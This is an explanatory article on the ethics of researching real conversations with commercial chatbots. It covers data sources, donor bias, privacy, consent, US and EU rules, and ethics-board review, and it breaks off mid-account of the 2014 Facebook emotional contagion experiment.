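# Research Ethics of Studying Real User Conversations with Commercial Chatbots

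## What chatbot conversations are and why studying them raises ethical questions

Chatbot conversation research studies the messages people exchange in everyday life with commercial chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Their conversations are private and often intimate, and most are held by the companies whose products the research would evaluate. Research ethics, the principles and rules on how scholars may treat the people they study, developed around clinics, laboratories and interviews, and it fits this material poorly.

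Suppose a university team wants to know how a popular chatbot answers users in distress, such as someone who writes that they cannot go on, and whether its answers change after the fortieth message. The team needs real conversations, which come from users who were not writing for a study.

### What a chat log holds

A chat log stores a person's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, along with other data about the user and the conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the files that 300 users obtained from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and shared for research. The researchers chose not to collect one file, which held the user's name, phone number and email address. The others held the prompts and replies, the time of each message, the model that produced each answer, the user's ratings of answers, a list of conversations the user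 had shared with others, and the PDFs and images exchanged.

Many logs also contain memory entries, which are short notes about the user that the software saves and draws on in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these entries from 80 ChatGPT users. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, especially in big career decisions. The researchers found no request from the user to save anything in 96% of cases. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but the percentage is too high for missed requests to explain much of it. A log can therefore include a description of the user that the user did not write and may never have read.

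The company stores all this, and the user sees only some of it. As OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains, an export, the copy of their data that users can request, cannot recover deleted chats, and people with business, enterprise and healthcare accounts cannot export their own data. OpenAI's temporary chats do not appear in the chat history. These gaps matter for the invented team because a conversation from a very bad night is the kind someone might delete or hold in temporary mode. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, points out more generally that companies keep more detailed and lasting records than their users can see or control.

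### Why researchers want the real thing

The team could avoid most of its ethical trouble by running a survey, but people often describe their own chatbot use inaccurately. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank the ways they used chatbots for personal questions, then had software classify the 140,834 messages in their histories. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. People underestimated how often they asked the chatbot to judge or decide for them, and overestimated how often they asked for help in thinking something through. The researchers acknowledge that some of the mismatch may come from participants interpreting the categories differently from the classifier, but nearly all participants accepted the analysis of their history as accurate once they saw it. People recalling a conversation they had in the middle of a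 crisis are unlikely to be more accurate.

The other option is simulation, in which a language model plays the user. This puts nobody's privacy at stake, and researchers can run as many conversations as they like. OpenAI tests ChatGPT on simulated long conversations about mental health. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for real ones in evaluations, though it still calls real users the gold standard. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, are more doubtful. They compared about 1,000 real conversations with versions in which seven simulators pursued the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also explained their circumstances more fully, expressed more joy and gave much more positive feedback.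 A chatbot that does well with such easy users may do worse with a real person who is terse, confused or angry.

Some simulators match real users better than others, so it would be wrong to reject them all. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares how real and simulated users respond after a chatbot challenges or endorses a position they have stated. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations, but the chatbot's stance affected three others about as much as it affected real users. Huang used a public collection of real conversations to tell the good simulators from the bad one. Simulation can reduce the number of real logs researchers need to read, but someone still has to read some of them to check how well the simulation matches real users.

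The strongest reason for using real logs is that they include long conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of the 19 had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Declarations of romantic interest, and chatbot messages claiming sentience, were much more common in longer conversations, a pattern that a test made of single questions would have missed. Safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, such talk may keep people typing, or people who are already absorbed may bring it up. A sample of 19 volunteers cannot show which explanation is right or how common any of this is among chatbot users.

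A user's history also changes what counts as a good answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, gathered the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. A language model scored the safety of the replies twice, first without context and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated safe without the profile were rated unsafe with it. Advice on fasting, for instance, is harmless to most adults but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. No clinician did the scoring, so the figures measure risk, not injury. Even so, the finding is uncomfortable for the invented team, which may have to read months of a distressed user's conversations to judge one reply.

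### How logs differ from social media posts

The habits researchers have formed over years of studying social media may not suit chatbot conversations. People write posts for others to read, even if they misjudge who will see them, whereas chatbot users are writing to a machine. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* often described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the exchange felt private and free of judgment. Cost, distance and stigma also push people towards chatbots for emotional support, according to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), which adds that users may have a limited understanding of how the systems store and process what they type. The feeling of privacy is partly mistaken, since courts can subpoena the conversations, US medical confidentiality law does not cover them, and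 the terms of service may allow the company to train new models on them.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Chatbot conversations ranked above emails and social media posts in sensitivity, but below text messages and phone calls. On average, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had asked for health or wellness advice and about a quarter had sought mental health support.

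Chat logs can also hold a large amount of information about one person. The 300 donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues, selected because they used ChatGPT regularly, had each exchanged about 2,750 prompts and replies with it over an average of nearly two years. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. They also had a language model guess the traits of 212 Indian users, first from their chats and then from their Google and YouTube records. Search queries revealed more about religion and income, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference. Unlike a collection of posts, which shows what someone chose to display, a long chat log can combine the kinds of private information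 found in a diary, a medical file and work correspondence.

Chatbot conversations also contain information about people other than the user. Cheng and colleagues list typical questions such as whether a text message means "she is upset" and whether a manager's criticism was unfair. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations concerned a dependent, such as a child. These third parties never used the product or accepted its terms. A person mentioned in a public post can at least come across it and object, but a woman whose friend has pasted her text message into ChatGPT has no way of knowing. If a user tells the chatbot that a husband's drinking is causing their distress, the hypothetical research team holds health information about two people and can ask at most one of them for consent.

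### The basic concepts

US research ethics rests on the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a national commission set out three principles. *Respect for persons* means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and giving extra protection to those whose capacity to decide is reduced. This principle is the basis for informed consent, which is voluntary agreement to a described study by someone who understands what it involves. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is different because it is a contract to use a product. *Beneficence* means keeping harm low and making the likely benefit worth the remaining risk. *Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. All three principles apply to the invented study. Its subjects are in distress, which may impair their judgment about taking part, and a leak could seriously harm them. The benefit of a safer chatbot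 would go mostly to other people who use it later.

The Common Rule, the federal regulation at 45 CFR 46, turns these principles into requirements. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information by interacting with them, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Under the second part of this definition, researchers who never contact users can still have human subjects. Private information includes information that people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view. The regulation's example is a medical record. An institutional review board (IRB), called an ethics committee in most other countries, reviews such research.

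European law sets rules according to the kind of data involved. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a log without a name is still personal data if someone could work out whose it is. Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Dash and colleagues used a language model to apply these definitions to ChatGPT's memory entries, and it marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. These percentages are approximate because the model agreed with human annotators about three-quarters of the time.

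Neither body of law quite explains what is wrong when information moves from one setting to another. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the move is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Tran and colleagues describe the five features the theory uses to characterize a flow of information: the kind of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which it passes, called the "transmission principle". A patient tells a doctor about symptoms in confidence, so a doctor who passes the same words to the patient's employer violates the norms of the clinic, even if every word is true and the transfer is secure. When the invented team receives a distressed user's messages, the recipient and the terms change, though the words stay the same.

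Chatbots have no settled norms of this kind, and Tran and colleagues tried to find out what norms are forming. Each of their 300 respondents judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent beforehand, anonymizing the conversations and removing personal details made the sharing more acceptable or less worrying. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, and respondents were no more accepting of university researchers than of insurance companies. This is unexpected under a theory in which the recipient matters. The researchers suggest that people may object to any sharing at all, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions people care about. The effects were also small. Collecting data without telling the user, instead of asking first, lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points from a baseline of 41, so academics should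 not assume that the public will approve of their research, even if they ask for consent.

### Fewer readers or more

Privacy is a reason to let as few people as possible read these logs. Each new reader takes the words further from the setting in which someone wrote them, and every copy can leak. But outside access also helps the public hold companies accountable. When a chatbot gives a distressed person a dangerous answer, the failure happens, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella put it, "inside private conversations, invisible to clinicians, family members, and regulators". If nobody outside the company can read those conversations, the public has to rely on the company's account of how its product behaves. Keeping researchers out also doesn't make the logs fully private, because the company still has them.

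Some companies accept part of this argument. Anthropic, which makes Claude, concedes that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real use and often publish analyses of their own questions. In 2026 it let three outside groups study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations through a tool that returned only categories and percentages, so the researchers never saw a conversation. This protected users, but Anthropic also reports that misleading categories are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations. Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities.

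The invented team will meet this conflict at every stage. It must first choose whether to get conversations from a public collection, from users who donate their logs, or from the company. It must find out whether an ethics committee has to review the work and what the committee will ask. It must decide whether to seek consent, from whom, and what to do about people it cannot reach. If it asks the company for data, it must agree on what the contract lets the company inspect or withhold. If the company refuses, the team can check whether the EU's Digital Services Act offers a legal route to the data. Once it has the logs, it must decide who may read them, how to store them, and whether it can publish even one sentence from them. A team member may read a message from someone who seems about to attempt suicide, so the team must agree beforehand on what that member will do. The team must also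 be free to report that the chatbot's answers are bad, whoever supplied the data.

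## Choosing where the conversations come from

The invented team can get real conversations in five main ways. It can download a public dataset, gather conversations that users have posted as links, ask users to donate their histories, reach an agreement with the company, or use a law that requires the company to give access. The best-known public datasets are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose creators offered free use of chatbots and released about a million conversations each. For donated histories, the team can recruit donors itself or get the data from a commercial panel, a firm that pays people to share data for research.

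| Route | Typical size | Who is missing | What researchers can read | Who can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 1 million to 4.7 million conversations, mostly short | Most regular users of commercial apps; people unwilling to have their chats published | Full text, but rarely one person's history | The host or the model's supplier can stop new collection; released copies remain |
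| Shared links | One conversation per link | People who never share; conversations people would rather hide | Full text of what the user picked | The user, by deleting the link; the company, by ending the feature |
| Direct donation | Tens of people to about 1,250 | People who refuse or cannot export; deleted chats | Up to several years of a person's conversations, often with survey answers | Donors; the company, by changing the export |
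| Paid panel | 2,626 people in one recent study | People outside the panel | De-identified conversations | The panel firm, as well as donors and the company |
| Company-held logs | Up to hundreds of millions of users | Users of other products | Outsiders usually get only totals and categories | The company |
| Legally required access | Depends on the request | Users of services the law does not cover | What the regulator approves | The regulator or a court |

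### Public datasets and shared links

WildChat's creators put a chatbot running on OpenAI's models online and let people use it without an account. *WildChat* (2024) reports that users consented in two steps, first by accepting an agreement on the collection and sharing of their data, and then by confirming a second message. The dataset contains whole conversations with some personal details removed, plus each user's approximate location and a scrambled form of their IP address. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, rates WildChat the best openly available resource of its kind. The dataset is free, and anyone can repeat an analysis of it.

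WildChat has few long conversations, however, so a team that wants to know what happens after the fortieth message would find little in it. Karnam and colleagues examined a later version with 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. Nearly 95% of the users had only one conversation, though some of these may be the same person, because the users had no accounts and researchers have to tell them apart by details such as IP addresses, which can change. The average conversation lasted 1.7 turns, where a turn is one prompt and one reply. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and a random 300 of them averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 among Karnam and colleagues' own 300 donors.

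Free-access users also differ from typical chatbot users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) argue that both big datasets lean towards technical users, who had to seek out a non-standard website. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models, but as Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, it leans towards open-source models offered through "arenas", sites where visitors try out and compare chatbots. Karnam and colleagues add that WildChat's users may have behaved differently because they knew others would read their conversations. They infer this from earlier research on how people behave when observed and did not measure it, but someone in crisis has an obvious reason to use a different service.

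Shared links have the advantage of coming from the commercial products themselves, but they include only conversations that somebody wanted to show to someone else, perhaps because they were funny, useful or alarming. A collection of links may therefore contain too many spectacular failures and too few conversations with people having an ordinary bad night. Researchers could measure this bias by comparing a person's shared conversations with the rest of their history, because a ChatGPT export includes a list of the conversations its owner has shared. Karnam and colleagues paid donors an extra dollar for that list. Whether researchers may use public links without asking is a separate question of consent.

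### How a donation works, and where it breaks down

Data donation relies on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A ChatGPT user requests an export from OpenAI, downloads the archive and opens the study's website. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, which used the same 1,252 donors as their work on health advice, a script in the donor's browser then removed names, email addresses and the account profile before the file went to the researchers' server. The researchers' software then sorted the archive into conversations and messages.

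The GDPR does not protect everyone who donates. Half of Karnam and colleagues' donors lived in the United States, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Those donors depended on local law, or on OpenAI's willingness to offer the same export everywhere. Some studies build their own export tools instead. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a purpose-built browser extension that exported Character.AI conversations and let users review and delete passages on their own computers before uploading anything.

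Exports vary by company and are incomplete. ChatGPT exports omit deleted and temporary chats, and some companies leave out whole kinds of information. Amani and colleagues collected exports from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and had to convert four formats into one. DeepSeek's files did not include the queries its chatbot had sent to search engines, so the researchers had to leave those fields blank.

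Filtering on the device has limits too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes descriptions of life events, workplaces and other people. Readers can also infer personal details that the filtered text doesn't state. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers unstated information about a person from their exported ChatGPT history, and 18 users assessed 215 of these inferences. In the researchers' example, a request for help with a sick-leave email can hint at the writer's health, job and relationship with a manager without naming anyone.

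Other studies filter the conversations after donors upload them. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, had 36 students upload their full histories to a secure server and anonymized them there before any researcher read them. This is easier to run, and the researchers can correct a faulty filter, but donors have to trust the server with the raw file. The text may also leave the server, because researchers often use commercial language models to classify it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sent conversations to AI companies under terms that forbid training on them. For most of their classification, Amani and colleagues sent each company's conversations only to that company's own models, so that no other company would receive them. A consent form that promises storage on a university server should mention these transfers.

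### What recent donation studies collected

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a panel of 2,626 people in the United States, whom the firm Measure Protocol recruited and paid. The histories covered July to October 2025 and contained more than 1.1 million prompts. The researchers received them without direct identifiers, divided them into about 395,000 single-topic conversations, and kept some 84,600 about finance or health. They searched these for signs that a user was struggling, such as repeating a request or asking what an answer meant.

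Gemini conversations had about four times the odds of repeated prompting, even after the researchers adjusted for the topic, the user's aim and features of the text. This doesn't show that Gemini is four times as confusing, because people chose their own chatbot, and those who chose Gemini may differ in ways the researchers could not see. Gemini also accounted for only about 3,000 of the conversations. A panel of this size gives researchers many examples of a fairly rare event, but it doesn't correct for people choosing their own chatbot.

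Amani and colleagues recruited donors directly and obtained a smaller but more varied collection. Their 613 donors supplied 171,264 conversations, along with records of when each chatbot searched the web and what it cited. About 310 donors used ChatGPT and roughly 100 used each of the other three products, but 84% of the conversations were with ChatGPT. Any figure for the whole collection therefore mostly reflects ChatGPT.

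Companion apps are harder to study this way. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika, and kept 145. They dropped transcripts that were too short and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which removed about four-fifths of the Character.AI transcripts but less than a fifth of the Replika ones. The filter makes sense for a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, because distress in role-play may belong to a character rather than the user. But the remaining transcripts are a minority of the donated Character.AI conversations, and some users may express real distress through a character.

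A few long transcripts dominated the Replika data, where the average length was 564 turns and the median was 30. A percentage calculated over all 26,492 turns would mostly describe a handful of people, so Chu and colleagues use the 47 conversations as their unit of analysis. The transcripts also lacked the settings that users had given their characters, so a cold or flattering reply might have come from the company's model or from the user's instructions.

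Donated exports can also show how a product works internally. To study ChatGPT's memory, Dash and colleagues searched the files of 80 donors for a system message confirming that the software had saved something. They matched each one with the user's preceding message and the text ChatGPT had stored. This produced the 2,050 entries, from 1,058 conversations and 65 of the 80 people. The researchers judged that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had written, and that 52% recorded something psychological, such as a desire or a belief. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive information unprompted, yet 35% of the donors had health information in memory. WildChat could not have shown this because its users chatted through a separate website, without ChatGPT's memory feature.

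### How donors differ from other users

Donated conversations go through several rounds of selection before researchers see them. People must first hear about the study, usually through a site that offers paid online work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited on one such site. Two-thirds of their donors were men, and many were students. A smaller share of donors than of adults in general held salaried office jobs, so the researchers expect their figures to understate use for work. Some studies also require a minimum amount of use. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes people who used ChatGPT only during one difficult week.

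Next, people must agree to hand over their data. Few studies measure who does, but *The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, of whom only 237 donated their conversations. Donors disclosed more to chatbots, had lower well-being and were more often single than non-donors. The paper's text and regression table conflict on whether donors used the app more or less intensely. Finally, donors may choose which conversations to give. Accepting only complete exports limits this choice, but people can still delete chats beforehand, and those with the most to hide may refuse to donate.

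An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users with 100 conversations each. One in ten users is "open" and talks about distress in 20% of conversations, compared with 2% for the others. Open users are also twice as likely to donate their conversations.

| | Open users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| All conversations about distress | 20,000 | 18,000 | 38,000 of 1,000,000 (3.8%) |
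| Donation rate | 6% | 3% | 3.3% |
| Donors | 60 | 270 | 330 |
| Donated conversations about distress | 1,200 | 540 | 1,740 of 33,000 (5.3%) |

Distress accounts for 5.3% of conversations in the donated sample, but the true figure is 3.8%, even though nobody lied. Recruiting ten times as many donors in the same way would reduce the random error but leave the bias. If donors could also remove conversations and held back half of those about distress, the figure would fall to 2.7%. The first bias raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and a researcher who sees only the donated files cannot tell which is stronger.

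*Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends surveying people who refuse to donate, because the results can correct part of the bias. If the survey shows that open users are 10% of all users but 18% of donors, the team can weight each group accordingly, and the estimate returns to 3.8%. This works only if the open users who donate resemble those who refuse. If the most distressed open users refuse, weighting can't correct for their absence. Collecting personal details also reduces privacy. Ammari and colleagues collected no demographic details from their 36 students, which protected the students but left no way to tell whom the sample represented.

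Random sampling would be better in principle, but few people may agree to take part. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes a tool for donating WhatsApp data, planned to approach 800 randomly chosen people in India but stopped after six days because so few took part. Young men were among the groups that donated at almost three times the overall rate, so the sample was skewed even though the people to approach were chosen at random.

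There is some evidence that donors are less unusual than this suggests. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, started with 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories. Of these, 425 later donated their records from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, and their daily ChatGPT use was similar to that of the people who declined. Everyone in the comparison had already donated once, so this is only mildly reassuring. The same study found that 68% of the 408 donors it analysed had used ChatGPT to help with a paid study at least once. Logs donated by people recruited through such sites therefore include a kind of work that most chatbot users never do. About three-quarters of the donors also regularly used other AI services, so a ChatGPT history may hold only part of what someone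 tells chatbots.

### Company logs and legal access

The company's own logs avoid most of these problems because they include users who would never volunteer. OpenAI's published description of ChatGPT use drew on a base of about 700 million weekly users. But outsiders received only summary statistics, sorted into categories that OpenAI had chosen, so they could not study topics that those categories did not separate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's category for practical guidance does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. When they grouped their donated conversations without OpenAI's categories, they found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil, which OpenAI had included in broader categories.

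Anthropic's pilot let outsiders use the company's logs to study their own questions, but the company can decide whether such a project continues. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act takes part of that decision away from companies, but only for the very large services the EU has designated. For most teams, donation is therefore the only way to get a person's whole history with a commercial product without the company's agreement or a regulator's approval.

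### Matching the route to the question

If the team wants to know how common a problem is, it needs company logs or legally required access, because only these cover nearly all the users. Donated histories are second best, and only if the team also surveys people who declined to donate and counts users and conversations separately. Public datasets and shared links cannot support such an estimate, but they are better for finding examples and for testing software, such as a program that detects messages about suicide, before anyone uses it on more private material.

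Complete donated histories are the best choice for studying how a problem unfolds. The sample can be small and skewed, as long as the team describes a pattern without claiming to know how often it occurs. A panel can supply more people, but the team should check beforehand that it will receive complete, dated histories rather than isolated conversations.

Testing whether a safeguard works requires a comparison in which little else changes. Amani and colleagues show one way to make such a comparison. They took 1,000 opening prompts from donated ChatGPT conversations, excluded any with personal information, and sent the same prompts to four companies' models. OpenAI's model searched the web for 140 of them and Anthropic's for 825, a difference that users' choices cannot explain. The method is weaker for long conversations, because a real user's second message responds to the first reply, and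 a new model would have given a different first reply. It also tests models outside the apps that people use.

A controlled study is better suited to testing whether a safeguard weakens over time. Chu and colleagues also analysed one in which 110 participants talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went on. Because participants knew they were in a study, the company could run a more realistic test by introducing a safeguard for a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' logs, if it were willing to let outsiders check the result.

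Since the hypothetical team wants to follow long conversations, it should start with complete chat histories donated by users and a short survey that people can answer even if they decline to donate. If the team later wants to say how many users receive a dangerous answer, it will need the company's logs.

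## Deciding whether ethics review applies and what it asks

The hypothetical team plans to collect donated chat histories and a short survey, and it needs to know whether an ethics committee must approve the study first. In the United States, the answer depends on a series of definitions in the Common Rule. A study may fall outside the rule, qualify for an exemption, or need approval from one reviewer or a full board.

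### Whose research the rule covers

The federal rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a company that studies its own users with its own money. Many universities apply the same standards to all their research, whoever pays for it, so a professor may need approval to read logs that a company employee can read without it. State law can also extend the rule's reach. Maryland, for example, requires human-subjects research in the state to follow the rule even without federal funding.

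If the rule applies to the institution, the board asks whether the project is research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An engineer who compares two versions of a chatbot to decide which one to release may not be doing research, but the comparison probably counts if the engineer also intends to publish a general finding about how people respond to chatbots. The rule excludes journalism and biography about particular people. It also excludes monitoring that a public health authority carries out or authorizes, including of injuries from consumer products. A health department could therefore collect reports of self-harm linked to chatbots without IRB review.

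The next test is whether the study has a human subject, who must be "a living individual". Suppose a couple give the team the ChatGPT history of their adult daughter, who has died. She is not a human subject, however private her messages are, because the rule protects people's choice to take part in research and their safety while they do. It leaves the interests of the dead to other laws and to the researchers' conscience. The GDPR does not cover the dead either, although EU countries may add protections. But the parents become human subjects if the team interviews them, and if the daughter wrote about her living brother's addiction, the log may hold identifiable private information about him. In a large anonymous collection, nobody knows which users have died, so the team should treat them all as living.

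### When a log involves a human subject

Research involves human subjects when the researcher obtains information by interacting with living people or intervening in their lives. Donation studies meet this test even if the team later removes the names, because it recruits people and asks them for files.

If the logs come from a company or a public collection, the team has no contact with users, so whether ethics review applies depends on whether the logs hold identifiable private information. A log is identifiable if the researcher, not just the company, knows or "may readily" find out whose it is. Under guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, data with code numbers in place of names can count as non-identifiable if the company keeps the key and an agreement stops the researchers from getting it.

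That guidance suits a spreadsheet of blood pressures better than two years of conversation, in which people mention their employer, their town and their illness. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) notes that research on non-identifiable information remains outside the rule, and that some commentators doubt the definition still protects privacy now that AI makes re-identification easier. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. One review board could accept long logs without names as non-identifiable, while another that had read a few of them could decide they are identifiable.

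### The exemption for existing data

Research with human subjects can still be exempt. Section 46.104(d)(4) covers secondary research, which uses information collected for another purpose. Two of its four grounds for exemption are relevant to most chatbot studies.

One ground for exemption is that the information is publicly available, even if it is sensitive and identifies people. A study of WildChat easily qualifies because anyone can download the dataset. Shared links are harder to classify. A board might consider a link public because anyone with the address can open it, or private because the user sent it to one friend.

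The other ground requires researchers to record the information in a way that does not readily identify anyone, and not to contact the people studied or try to re-identify them. Researchers who read logs on the company's computers and record only codes, such as "mentions self-harm at message 43", probably qualify. Those who copy the full text qualify only if the text itself does not identify anyone.

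This exemption can also apply to children's data, unlike the one for surveys. Researchers might therefore be able to study teenagers' existing Character.AI logs under an exemption but need review to send the same teenagers a questionnaire. Neither ground depends on how distressing the content is. The regulation does not specify who decides that a study is exempt, but universities commonly have their IRB office decide so that researchers do not judge their own work.

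The table shows how these tests would probably apply to different versions of the team's study at a university that follows the Common Rule, though a board could reasonably decide differently.

| What the team does | Does it have human subjects? | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Counts topics in a public dataset | Perhaps not; if so, the data are public | None, or a finding that the study is exempt |
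| Reads conversations that users shared as links | Yes, if the text identifies people | Exempt if the board considers the links public |
| Receives only totals from the company | Usually not | None, though the office may want to confirm this |
| Receives full conversations without names from the company | Depends on what the text reveals | Anything from none to full review |
| Collects donated histories and a survey | Yes, through interaction | Expedited or full |
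| Changes what the chatbot tells users | Yes, through intervention | Expedited or full, depending on risk |

### What the board asks

If no exemption applies, the study gets either expedited or full review. In an expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members decide for the whole board. To qualify, a study must involve no more than minimal risk and belong to a category on a federal list, which includes research on records collected for other purposes. Risk is minimal if the potential harm is no more likely or severe than the harms of daily life or routine examinations. Expedited reviewers can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it. A full board has at least five members, including someone from outside the institution and someone whose main concerns are not scientific. It decides by majority vote at a meeting.

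Review boards could disagree about how risky the invented study is. One board might reason that the study adds little risk because the company already holds the histories and each donor chooses to share a copy. Another might note that some donors have written about suicide, and that someone could lose a job or a marriage over a single leak. Both arguments fit the definition, which combines the likelihood and size of harm but gives no rule for weighing a small chance of a very large harm.

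Reviewers apply the same criteria under either procedure. The team must keep risks as low as sound research design allows, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It must choose participants fairly, protect their privacy, and obtain informed consent unless the board waives it. Vulnerable participants need extra safeguards. For this study, a board would probably ask what happens if a researcher finds a message about suicide.

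Under the rule, boards should also not count the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of research. For example, a board should not reject the team's study because the results might lead to tighter regulation of chatbots.

### Three recent studies

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied romantic and fictional roleplay on Character.AI. New York University's IRB judged the work exempt from full board review before the team collected any data. The team collected the descriptions that people had written for 5.76 million chatbots, all visible without an account, and analyzed 2,468 of them along with 2,078 Reddit posts. The paper does not state the ground for the exemption, but the one for publicly available information would fit. Because the team did not read users' chats, a researcher who wants to read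 private Character.AI conversations could not rely on this decision as a precedent.

Even so, the team did not name the Reddit communities, and it reworded quotations so that a search would not lead to the writer. One forum, for people who considered themselves addicted to the chatbots, was so small that the team merged its posts with similar ones from elsewhere. An exemption removes the federal requirements, but the people who wrote the posts could still be embarrassed or exposed.

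Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, report that their study had no ethics review. They examined sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking service where parents look for partners for their adult children. The main analysis used 60 conversations with human sales agents, while the pilot and a separate analysis of sales behavior included conversations with an AI agent. The researchers describe the work as an internal evaluation under the platform's user agreement. They suggest that the US exemption for secondary research might have covered the study, since they replaced names and removed phone numbers and locations.

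A US board might well have agreed that the study was exempt, but only the researchers who carried it out made that judgment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that accepting terms of service is not informed consent to published research, and that the users included elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure. Some had made impulsive purchases late at night. The exemption does not require anyone to consider that vulnerability, whereas a board reviewing the study could have asked what the researchers would do for a parent who was being pressed to buy. Chen and colleagues' openness about these problems is useful to readers, and they recommend formal review for future studies that collect new data or test changes on users.

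The ethics board at the researchers' institution approved the donation study by Amani and colleagues. Participants learned about the risks and gave explicit consent before uploading anything. Under the Common Rule, this study would count as human-subjects research because the team dealt directly with its donors. Amani and colleagues do not say whether one reviewer or a full board approved it. Researchers often leave this out, so the invented team can't learn from published studies how much scrutiny to expect.

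### The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

In July 2014, the journal *PNAS* published Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about a paper it had printed the month before by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers with Cornell University affiliations, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. Verma called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

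The experiment tested whether emotions spread between people through what they read online. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. Software labeled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For some users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever they loaded the feed. For others, the same happened to negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The hidden posts remained visible on friends' own pages.

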